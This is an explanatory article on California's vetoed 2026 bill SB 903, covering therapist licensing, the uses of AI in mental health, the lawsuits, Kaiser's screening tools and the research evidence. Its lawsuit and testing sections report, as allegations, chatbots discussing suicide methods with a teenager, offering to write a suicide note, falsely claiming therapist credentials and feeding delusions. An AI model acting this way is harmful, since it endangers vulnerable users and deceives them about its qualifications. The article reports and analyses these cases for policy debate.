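# California's SB 903: the 2026 bill to restrict AI chatbots in mental health treatment

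## What SB 903 was and what happened to it

Senate Bill 903 (SB 903) was a 2026 California bill that would have restricted the use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy. Two of its rules became widely known. One would have barred companies from advertising psychotherapy provided by companion chatbots, which are programs built to meet a user's social needs through humanlike, continuing conversation. The other would have required a licensed professional, such as a psychologist or a clinical social worker, to review and approve what an AI system decides or recommends in a patient's treatment. The Legislature passed the bill on 31 August 2026 with almost no votes against it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, so it did not become law.

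Without the veto, SB 903 would have become law. A California bill becomes law without the governor's signature if he does not act by the deadline, which was 30 September in 2026, according to law firm WilmerHale's session review, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom signed several other AI bills that month. One of them, SB 1119, adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots, so people who recall a new California chatbot law from September 2026 may be thinking of it.

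Bill trackers add to the confusion by making SB 903 look active. CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), an entry in the news organization's legislative database, still gave the bill's status as "In Progress" on 4 December 2026. Both that entry and LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) list the last action as "Consideration of Governor's veto pending." That phrase is routine. The California State Assembly (2024) used it on an October 2024 agenda for a housing bill that Newsom had vetoed in July, with a note that the Legislature has 60 calendar days, excluding joint recesses, to take up a veto. An override needs two-thirds of each house, and CalMatters (2024) reported in its review of the 2024 vetoes that none had succeeded since 1979. The Legislature can no longer override the veto of SB 903 because the two-year session in which the bill passed ended on 30 November 2026. A legislator who wants the same rules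 would have to introduce a new bill.

Much of the press coverage dates from before the outcome. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) correctly reported on 6 August that the bill was before the Assembly's fiscal committee, as did CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) the same month. The committee approved the bill on 13 August and the Assembly amended it again on 21 August, so neither article describes the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed and sent to the governor. GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces that text. So's headline, about blocking chatbots in mental health treatment, was also broader than the bill, which would not have stopped people from discussing depression with ChatGPT or therapists from continuing to use AI to write up their notes.

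State senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, introduced SB 903 on 21 January 2026. He had also written SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots. Four organizations co-sponsored SB 903, which in Sacramento means that they asked for the bill and campaigned for it. They were the National Union of Healthcare Workers, the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, the California Psychological Association and the California Behavioral Health Association. Padilla told CalMatters that AI may do administrative work and support clinicians but may not practice psychotherapy. His distinction rests on California's licensing system, which grants the right to practice.

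### How California licenses psychotherapy

California has no single license for psychotherapists. Several professions may treat mental disorders, each under its own statute, and a board grants and revokes the licenses for each profession. The Board of Psychology licenses psychologists. The Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses marriage and family therapists, clinical social workers, professional clinical counselors and educational psychologists. Psychiatrists are physicians and need a medical license, while the Board of Registered Nursing oversees nurses who specialize in psychiatry. These boards are all part of the state's Department of Consumer Affairs, which reflects their purpose of protecting the people who buy the service.

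Candidates for a license must complete a degree, work under supervision for a period and pass examinations before practicing independently, according to the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026), the analysis for the bill's first hearing. They see patients during this training under a licensed supervisor, so the bill's list of "licensed professionals" covered 18 groups, including associates, trainees and social work interns as well as psychiatrists and psychologists. It also included school psychologists, who hold a state credential for work in schools.

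The board's role continues after it issues the license. Practitioners must tell clients that they are licensed, and usually also how to verify the license and contact the board. Anyone can look up most licensees in the online system BreEZe and file a complaint there. Complaints start much of the boards' work, so the Senate Committee on Appropriations, in *SB 903* (2026), expected the cost of enforcing the bill to depend on the number of complaints and resulting investigations. A board that finds misconduct can discipline the practitioner and, in the worst cases, take away the license.

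State law forbids anyone to practice psychology or claim to be a psychologist without a license from the Board of Psychology, and similar prohibitions cover the other professions. Under the state's medical licensing law, diagnosing or treating a mental condition without the proper license is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in county jail, or both.

A chatbot holds no license because the degree, supervised hours with patients, and examination required for one all presuppose a human being. A software company cannot meet these requirements either. It can hire licensed therapists, but their licenses do not extend to its product. According to the Senate business committee's analysis, chatbots also have no legal obligation to follow the ethical rules that bind clinicians, such as keeping a patient's confidences or reporting a threat of harm to the patient or to others.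 If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a licensing board has no license to suspend.

The American Psychological Association warned the Federal Trade Commission in December 2024 that chatbots might be operating outside the licensing laws, and argued that the ban on unlicensed people calling themselves psychologists should also apply to software. The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association, which opposed SB 903 unless it was amended, argued that AI psychotherapy is already illegal because only licensed people may provide or advertise psychotherapy, and that a new prohibition is therefore redundant. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis from July, describes both arguments. The wording of the statutes partly supports the hospitals and doctors, since it forbids "any person" to practice without a license. But their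 argument also assumes that a company is practicing psychology when its software talks to a user.

### Four uses of AI in mental health

People debating the bill often failed to distinguish between four uses of AI that differ in who talks to the software and what its maker promises.

OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that drafts letters, writes computer code and answers questions about panic attacks. OpenAI did not build it as a treatment, but many people use it for emotional support, partly because it is largely free and always available. No licensed professional oversees those conversations.

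Companion chatbots offer users a relationship. Replika users design an avatar's appearance and choose its role, such as friend, and the program keeps up the conversation over weeks or months. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development noted that the makers of such apps do not claim to treat anything. On some services, however, the companion can play a therapist. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and Vox (2025) saw the record of a chat with one that played a psychologist. When the user wrote that their parents were abusive, the character replied that it was glad the user trusted it enough to share this. The company pointed to its disclaimers, which told users that the character was not a real person. In August 2026 CalMatters described a chatbot character named "Psychologist" that claimed expertise in empathy and described its own expression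 softening. Below this, a line in smaller type told users to treat everything it said as fiction.

Therapy chatbots are chatbots that companies design or sell to relieve mental health problems. Wysa, for example, leads users through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, an established treatment that works on harmful habits of thought, and can support patients between sessions with a human therapist. Older therapy chatbots follow scripts. The user picks a preset reply or types a few words, and the program answers with lines its designers wrote in advance, often with advice from clinicians. This makes a dangerous reply unlikely, but the program may fail to notice a crisis. Generative AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Replika compose a new answer each time, which makes them more natural to talk to but harder to vet. Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot launched in 2017, closed its consumer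 app in 2025, when it served roughly 1.5 million people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the closure to trouble with federal rules on marketing authorization and to competition from products like ChatGPT.

The border of this category is uncertain even for well-known products, which complicates a law that depends on what a company claims about its product. The Senate business committee's analysis treated Wysa as a wellness app whose maker makes no medical claims. The analysis from the committee's Assembly counterpart described it as a tool designed to provide clinical therapy. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office on the bill's passage, listed Wysa among products that companies offer as "AI Therapists".

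The fourth use is inside the clinic, by therapists and health systems. The most common tool is the note-taker, or ambient scribe. It listens to the session, picks out the clinically relevant points and drafts a note, which the therapist corrects and signs before it enters the patient's record. Products such as Mental Note AI and TherapyFuel automate therapists' notes, and more than a quarter of the psychiatrists in an American Psychiatric Association survey use AI for this purpose. Other software may propose a diagnosis or a treatment plan.

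Patients use screening tools before they have met anyone. Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital system, has an online "e-visit" for people who think they may have anxiety or depression. They fill in a multiple-choice questionnaire, and the tool instantly generates recommendations for their care, according to a complaint by the National Union of Healthcare Workers. The union argues that a licensed professional is unlikely to have read the answers that quickly. Kaiser told CalMatters that the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions. The union's policy director called the tool a "black box", and it was unclear whether SB 903 would have covered it.

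Supporters and opponents of the bill were mostly talking about different software. Lawsuits over suicides gave the bill its urgency, and they concern companion and general-purpose chatbots such as Character.AI and ChatGPT. Opponents objected mainly to the limits on tools used in clinics, especially intake and screening tools. The bill's two best-known rules show a similar difference. The advertising ban named only companion chatbots, while the review requirement applied to AI used in connection with psychotherapy services or with screening for them.

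### What the bill contained

The bill would have added a chapter to California's Business and Professions Code, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Besides banning certain advertising, the chapter would have limited providers of psychotherapy services to using AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and supplementary support, such as drafting notes and tracking progress. A licensed professional would have had to review and approve any AI output that made therapeutic decisions, communicated with patients as a therapist would, recommended treatment, detected emotions or screened patients, with an exception for some conversational tools that federal regulators had approved or cleared. This review would not have been required for suggesting that a person see a professional, scoring a standard questionnaire and passing on the result, or handling appointments.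 Patients would have had to consent before AI recorded or transcribed their sessions. The chapter would also have divided responsibility between clinicians and their employers, applied the state's medical privacy law to AI in therapy records, and given enforcement to the licensing boards and other health care enforcement agencies. It would have exempted religious counseling, peer support, self-help materials, training simulations and certain research.

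## Why lawmakers wanted limits: demand, harms and the evidence

Nearly one-third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, a May 2026 press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The release gives no source for the figure, but opponents of SB 903 did not dispute the shortage. TechNet, a technology trade group, told CalMatters that every county in the state is short of behavioral health workers.

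In a statement reproduced in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), Padilla argued that companies were exploiting the shortage by marketing software as "therapy" to people who needed help. TechNet thought the shortage was a reason to let software speed up patient intake.

Cost and stigma also keep people away from therapists. Nearly half of American adults with mental health needs report barriers to care, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026). A chatbot requires no appointment or insurer's approval, and users can tell it things they would be embarrassed to tell a person.

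### How many people use chatbots for support

CalMatters' estimate that one in eight teenagers and young adults use chatbots for mental health advice matches a national survey by McBain, Bozick, Diliberti and colleagues, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025). In early 2025 they asked 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought advice from a chatbot when they felt sad, angry or nervous. About 13% had, rising to 22% among those aged 18 to 21. Two-thirds of those who had sought advice did so at least monthly, and more than nine in ten found it helpful. The survey is almost two years old, so the share may well be higher today.

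The Assembly committee cited a study of adults in which nearly half of respondents with mental health challenges had used a chatbot for psychological support. *Large Language Models as Mental Health Resources* (2025), by Rousmaniere, Zhang, Li and Shah, surveyed 499 people who had mental health conditions and already used AI chatbots. The share of all people with such conditions who turn to a chatbot for support must therefore be smaller.

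Claims that chatbot therapy is popular need similar care. Padilla's office cited a Harvard Business Review report that ranked therapy and companionship among the top uses of ChatGPT. The ranking was based on online forum posts about how people used AI, so it reflects the uses people found worth writing about. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) classified actual messages from adults' consumer accounts and found that only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection.

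OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week, a small share of the total, had conversations with signs of suicidal thinking or planning. It said that ChatGPT encourages these users to speak to a professional and points them to resources such as the 988 crisis line. The estimate does not measure whether the conversations helped users or made things worse, which is the issue in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

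### Maria Raine's testimony and the suits against OpenAI

Padilla brought Maria Raine as a witness when the Senate's privacy committee heard SB 903 on 20 April 2026. Raine is a licensed clinical social worker whose son Adam died by suicide on 11 April 2025, at age 16. "AI technology killed my son," she told the senators, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026).

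Raine said she and her husband had not known how badly Adam was struggling. After his death they looked for an explanation and found his conversations with ChatGPT. By her account, Adam had expressed suicidal thoughts to it for more than a month. ChatGPT discussed methods with him and offered to write a suicide note. When he wanted to leave a sign that might lead someone to stop him, it told him not to. She said ChatGPT mentioned suicide almost 1,300 times, about six times as often as Adam did.

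Comparing the chatbot with her own work, Raine told the committee that she has a legal and ethical duty to intervene when a client discloses a suicide plan. She screens clients for suicide risk before every session. ChatGPT did not contact emergency services or Adam's parents. Raine believes her son would not have become suicidal without the chatbot.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). If he did have those earlier thoughts, that counts against Raine's belief about how her son's suicidal thoughts began, but ChatGPT could still have made them more dangerous. A program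 could recommend help 100 times and still do harm in its other replies.

Raine and her husband Matthew sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for homework in 2024 and came to rely on it for emotional support. In their complaint, they blame the product's design. *She says ChatGPT is responsible for her son's death*, Wolffe's April 2026 article for the Sacramento Bee, reports their allegation that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and that this overrode its safety protocol when a user expressed a wish to self-harm.

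The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered the coordination of 13 suits alleging that ChatGPT caused mental health harms, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the cases' shared evidence and legal questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, puts the number at 12. The plaintiffs' motion described eight of the suits. Five of these were over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so a law that protected only minors would not have covered three of them.

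The proceeding was still at an early stage in August 2026, when Judge Ethan P. Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The families' claims about ChatGPT's part in the deaths therefore remain allegations.

More suits followed Newsom's veto. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of calling its products safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The alleged harms include encouraging delusions and assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Also on 14 October, lawyers at the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law and their co-counsel filed four more private suits in San Francisco. One is over the death of a 15-year-old, according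 to Tech Justice Law (2026).

SB 903 probably would not have done much for someone like Adam Raine. He was using a general-purpose chatbot at home, with no therapist or clinic involved, while most of the bill's rules were for providers of psychotherapy services. His mother, Maria Raine, told the committee that the bill would make clear that AI is not exempt from the ban on practicing therapy without a license. She had also come to Sacramento to support SB 1119 and another bill, AB 2023, which at that stage would have required companies to make chatbots safer for children by design and to alert parents to worrying conversations. Those requirements addressed the failures she described much more directly.

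### The suits against Character.AI

The cases against Character.AI were more relevant to SB 903 because in two of them the chatbot had allegedly posed as a therapist. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, she alleged that a chatbot had falsely told him it had been a licensed therapist since 1999.

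The parents of a Texas boy with autism, known in court papers as J.F., brought the other suit. They said he had become violent toward them and lost 20 pounds. They later discovered he had been confiding in a fictional psychologist on the service. When he asked this character about a conflict, it replied that his "entire childhood" seemed to have been stolen from him and asked whether he felt it was too late to get that time back. A human therapist who spoke to a distressed child this way could face a complaint to a licensing board.

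No court decided whether the chatbots caused these harms. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The federal court in Florida dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

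Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company said it would keep operating while it looked for a buyer.

### What therapists at Kaiser reported

SB 903 went beyond concerns about companion and general-purpose chatbots and also restricted software inside clinics. The National Union of Healthcare Workers, one of the bill's sponsors, had pressed for those limits. Its policy director, Benjamin Eichert, told CalMatters that the bill covered triage and screening because providers had adopted AI fastest there. The union represents about 2,400 mental health professionals at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California.

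One of them, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, said in Padilla's May press release that therapists had already seen AI recommend "the wrong type of treatment" for patients. In July she told San Francisco's Board of Supervisors that she had seen AI make errors in patient care, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*. She is a clinician reporting first-hand, but outsiders cannot check her statements because neither the release nor KQED's report identifies the software, the number of patients or what happened to them.

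The union has given much more detail about Kaiser's e-visit, the online screening questionnaire. Its 20 July complaint to the state's Department of Managed Health Care and the federal Department of Labor describes how patients used to enter care (National Union of Healthcare Workers, 2026). A licensed therapist spent 10 to 15 minutes on the phone with each new patient, took a brief history, asked about self-harm and violence, made a preliminary diagnosis and chose the next step.

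Patients who use the e-visit instead answer 15 multiple-choice questions about the previous two weeks. Seven make up the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire, and the other eight come from the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Kaiser left out the ninth PHQ-9 question, about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Kaiser's opening page tells people who have thoughts of harming themselves to call their local clinic instead, but none of the 15 questions would identify a suicidal patient who missed or ignored that instruction.

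The union's evidence comes from four runs of the questionnaire over seven weeks, with answers that ranged from minimal to severe symptoms. Time stamps on the screens show that the recommendation appeared within seconds each time. The union says state law requires a clinician to read the answers first, and the timing is good evidence that none did. The runs are weaker evidence of bad care because, in one from April for example, the answers indicated moderate depression and anxiety and the tool recommended virtual sessions with a therapist, which is not an obvious mistake.

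The union also objects to relying on scores. On the PHQ-9, a total of 9 counts as mild depression and a total of 10 as moderate, although patients with those scores may be almost equally ill. A clinician can also ask how long the symptoms have lasted or whether the patient can still work.

Kaiser denies using AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions. It told KQED that the e-visit connects patients to care more quickly, that it is not the only way to get care, and that every screen shows a phone number for reaching a live person. In a December 2025 article about e-visits in general, Kaiser said that a health professional reviews patients' answers and that patients receive a reply within four hours. The union argues that the instant referrals contradict this article.

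The union's concerns went beyond software. Its earlier complaint (National Union of Healthcare Workers, 2025) accused Kaiser of having unlicensed clerical staff triage patients by phone. According to the union, these staff read scripted questions in calls that usually last under three minutes, and an algorithm determines the referral. Kaiser says it trains the staff to pass emergencies to clinicians. In the process the complaint describes, a patient can speak to a person without any professional judging the case.

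The Department of Managed Health Care has confirmed that it is investigating the e-visit complaint but is keeping the details confidential, according to Abridged's *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*. The union filed the complaint during a long contract dispute in which, it says, Kaiser resisted promising not to replace therapists with AI. The union therefore has an interest in the outcome, but the time stamps are no less informative. Since 2023, Kaiser has agreed to pay more than $231 million in settlements after state and federal investigations of its behavioral health services. Kaiser says it now consistently meets the state's rules on timely care.

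### Trials of therapy chatbots

Padilla told the Senate committee that "an abundance of research" shows that chatbots for mental health support do more harm than good. The published trials of therapy chatbots do not support so broad a claim. Users' symptoms improved in most of them, although the trials were small and short.

The Assembly committee cited an early trial of the scripted chatbot Woebot. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, randomly assigned 70 students to Woebot or to an e-book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen significantly in the Woebot group but not in the e-book group. The committee wrote that anxiety fell too, which is true but misleading because it fell in both groups, so the trial gave no reason to credit Woebot with the change.

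Therabot, a generative AI chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built for treatment, has stronger evidence behind it. Padilla's office listed a "Therabot" among products that companies advertise as AI therapists, but the Dartmouth chatbot was a research tool and not on sale during its trial. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

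Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting group after four weeks. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and concerns about weight and eating also decreased more in the Therabot group. Researchers usually call differences of this size, about 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, medium to large. On average, participants used the program for more than six hours in total.

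The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is a weak test because people on the list knew they were getting nothing, and any regular attention might have helped them. It does not show how Therabot compares with a human therapist, a self-help book or ChatGPT. The researchers also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, for whom a bad reply is most dangerous. Therabot ran on adapted versions of Falcon and Llama 2, models from 2023 that are far less capable than today's. A newer model might treat people better, but the trial cannot show that it would be equally safe.

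The evidence on Wysa is less rigorous. The Assembly committee cited a study of a service for health care workers during the COVID-19 pandemic (Chang, Sinha, Roy and Wong, 2024). Users were three times as likely to complete therapy sessions if they used Wysa's AI tools between sessions. But the study was not randomized, and workers who chose to use the tools may have already been more motivated to finish therapy.

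The committee also reported that therapy chatbots have about half the effect of traditional cognitive behavioral therapy. The figure is plausible, but it is weak evidence because it came from a post on a website called Build MVP Fast. The committee concluded more broadly that these chatbots may offer real support, mostly to people whose problems are mild or moderate. That cautious conclusion fits the trials better than Padilla's statement did.

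In a survey of psychiatrists and counselors that NBC New York reported in February 2026, more than 90% feared that companion chatbots would deepen social withdrawal and worsen delusions or self-harm among people in crisis. Half of the psychiatrists and over 70% of the counselors worried that using AI in mental health care would worsen mental health overall. The fears about companion chatbots are compatible with the trial results, because the trials tested a different kind of product, such as Therabot. The broader worry about AI in mental health care is harder to reconcile with the trials, but it is a prediction, and the survey did not measure patient outcomes.

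### How chatbots answer people in crisis

Padilla most prominently cited research from Stanford University. The Senate committee's analysis quotes a university news article about the research, which said that AI therapy chatbots "may" be less effective than human therapists and could contribute to stigma and dangerous responses. In the study itself, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb, Agnew and colleagues tested what the programs wrote. No patients received treatment, so the study did not measure effectiveness as a trial would.

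In one experiment, researchers gave language models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles, then asked questions such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. The models expressed more stigma toward people with schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than toward people with depression. Larger and newer models did no better than older ones.

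Another experiment tested how chatbots replied to users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one message, a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York. A good therapist would notice the possible suicide risk and ask about it. Noni, a chatbot on the support platform 7 Cups, expressed sympathy about the job and then gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. Other chatbots went along with a user who claimed to be dead.

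The researchers put the same messages to 16 human therapists, who responded appropriately 93% of the time. The general-purpose models gave inappropriate answers at least a fifth of the time, and the commercial therapy chatbots did worse. The researchers used only a handful of messages and chose hard ones, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary conversations. Still, the programs missed risks that nearly all the therapists recognized.

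The models in this study, which included GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models, are now old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so most ChatGPT users could no longer choose it when lawmakers relied on the study in April. Anyone can still download and run the Llama models, so a small company could be selling a therapy app based on one of them today.

OpenAI says its later models handle conversations about suicide and self-harm better. In October 2025 it tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult ones and judged that 91% of the answers met its standards, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations and set the standards, so the figures are better evidence of improvement than of safety.

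*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) examined the health service that OpenAI had launched in January of that year. The researchers wrote 60 medical cases and varied details such as the patient's background, which produced 960 responses. The service underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. In cases that involved suicidal thoughts, its crisis message appeared more reliably when the patient described no method than when the patient described one, although a specific method usually means greater danger. Most of the cases concerned physical illness, and OpenAI has since released newer models, but the findings bear directly on SB 903 because judging urgency is what the bill called triage.

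Most of these tests also use single messages or short exchanges, while the lawsuits focus on long conversations. Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT over months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. A model that passes a test with one alarming message could still give a dangerous reply after weeks of intimate conversation.

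### Would review by a professional help?

SB 903 sought to address these problems mainly by having a licensed professional review and approve what AI does in treatment. None of the trials or tests above compared AI under such review with the same AI working alone. The closest evidence comes from the Therabot trial, where staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

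These 28 interventions support some human oversight, since even a program built by clinical researchers needed correcting. They also mean that nobody knows how the participants would have fared without the staff. But the staff read messages after Therabot had sent them, so the trial supports monitoring and leaves open whether prior approval would be any safer. Having a therapist approve every reply in advance would be slower and more expensive, and users would lose much of the benefit of getting immediate answers at any hour.

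The Stanford results only indirectly support having therapists review AI recommendations, because the therapists recognized dangerous messages while answering patients themselves. Reviewing recommendations is a different task, especially for someone who has dozens to check and has found most of them acceptable. Training may also be a problem. In an American Psychiatric Association survey cited by Padilla's office, 80% of members were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI.

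For intake tools, the downside of review depends on how long patients would wait for it. Robert Boykin of TechNet said the bill would put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of software that helps patients reach care faster. If a clinician can check a questionnaire within four hours, as Kaiser's article describes, the delay matters little for a patient with mild anxiety, and the check may greatly help a suicidal patient. If a shortage of clinicians stretches the wait to a week, the delay could do more harm than the errors the check catches. Neither the union nor TechNet offered figures on how long reviews would take or how many mistakes they would prevent.

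Clinician review also would not have covered most of the people in the usage surveys. A 19-year-old who asks ChatGPT for advice has no clinician to approve the answer. The strongest evidence of danger concerns conversations like these, and their safety depends much more on how companies design and test their chatbots than on review.

The committee's chair, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, supported SB 903 but questioned whether anyone knows what AI's limits are. He said many of the apparent limits had changed since he became chair. He pointed out that California regulates barbers more strictly than AI. The state has agencies that oversee other fields and learn as they change, he said, but it had none for AI, so legislators had to write their answers into statute.

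## The ban on advertising chatbots as therapy

Under section 4989.84(a) of the enrolled bill, no individual, corporation or entity could "advertise or otherwise purport to offer" psychotherapy services provided by companion chatbots. The ban included "claiming the companion chatbot is a therapist or provides therapy."

The ban would have applied to anyone, including software companies that employed no clinicians. It would also have covered hospitals and licensed psychologists, even if a professional supervised the chatbot.

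Federal approval would not have exempted a chatbot from the advertising ban either. In the text on GovBuddy, the next subdivision, on review by professionals, made an exception for chatbots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared for talking to patients and that complied with federal health privacy law, but the advertising ban did not. A company could therefore have treated patients with an FDA-cleared companion chatbot but could not have advertised that it did. The omission may have been an accident. The June version exempted FDA-approved tools from the whole chapter, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had that exemption deleted because it made the narrower one for patient communication pointless. The committee's explanation did not mention advertising.

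### What counts as a companion chatbot

The bill's definition of a companion chatbot came from SB 243, Padilla's 2025 law. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601*, a companion chatbot must be an artificial intelligence system, meaning it infers from its input how to generate outputs. Older therapy chatbots that only pick from prewritten lines may not qualify. The system must also have a natural language interface that lets people type or speak to it in ordinary language, and give "adaptive, human-like responses".

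The last and most important element is that the chatbot must be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing humanlike features and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. A chatbot can meet this requirement even if its maker did not intend it as a companion.

Section 22601 excludes three kinds of product:

- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance
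- video game characters that can only discuss the game and cannot talk about mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response

Lawyers and legislators have described the statute's definition of a companion chatbot differently, which matters most for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, in *California Companion Chatbot Bill*, concluded that a chatbot's purpose does not decide whether the definition covers it. A law-firm update on the legal news site Mondaq, *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, described a narrower category of chatbots "designed to engage users" in ways that can meet social or emotional needs. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's bill analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), described companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically"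 for emotional support and similar uses. The statute's definition contains neither "designed" nor "marketed", so the broader reading by Bass, Berry & Sims fits it better. The exclusion for productivity tools does not cover ChatGPT, because it applies only to bots with no other use.

SB 1119, the children's safety law that Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, also supports the broad reading of "companion chatbot". It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies like OpenAI could face liability under it. The law exempts employers that provide companion chatbots only to their staff (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Few employers provide chatbots for companionship, so the exemption makes most sense if the term includes general-purpose chatbots.

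SB 1119 kept section 22601's definition of "companion chatbot" and used it for its own rules. It amended the neighboring section 22602. SB 300, another Padilla bill that was before an Assembly committee in July 2026, also proposed to amend only section 22602, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026).

### What counts as offering psychotherapy

The ban covered only offers of "psychotherapy services", which the bill defined as services to diagnose or treat a person's mental health or substance use disorder. It did not cover advertising a chatbot as good company for lonely people, because that is not an offer to diagnose or treat a disorder.

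The definition excluded religious counseling and peer support, but a chatbot could not have qualified as either, because religious counseling had to come from clergy or other religious leaders, and peer support had to come from people with "lived experience" of mental illness or recovery from addiction.

The bill also exempted self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer psychotherapy services". A book about coping with grief clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether an interactive chatbot counts as "materials", but the answer would rarely have mattered for advertising. The exemption could have covered only chatbots that do not purport to offer psychotherapy services, and those would not have violated the advertising ban anyway.

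The word "therapy" in the ban's second sentence is harder to interpret because the bill did not define it. On one reading, calling a companion chatbot a therapist would have been enough to break the rule. But if the second sentence only gives examples of what the first prohibits, the company would also have had to suggest that the chatbot treats a disorder. The first reading is more natural, since most people who see "AI therapist" will expect treatment for a mental health problem.

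### An app sold as an "AI therapist"

The ban would almost certainly have applied to an app sold as an "AI therapist". Two of the bill's sponsors, the state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, named TherapistGPT and "Abby-Your AI Therapist" among their examples. Such names match the ban's second sentence almost word for word. The maker could not have avoided the ban by arguing that its app provides no real psychotherapy, because "purport" includes false offers.

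The maker's best argument would have been that the app was not a companion chatbot. An app that forgets the user after each session might be unable to sustain a relationship. But a maker could not rely on the argument that its app was built for treatment, not friendship. SB 1119 bars companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health unless they are designed to do so and the FDA regulates them as medical devices. That exception would be unnecessary if a chatbot designed for treatment could never be a companion chatbot.

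### An app sold for "wellness" or "stress"

If the same maker had advertised the same software as a way to manage stress, the ban probably would not have applied, because stress is not in itself a mental health disorder. Advertising software as a treatment for depression would have violated the ban even if the advertisement never used the word "therapy".

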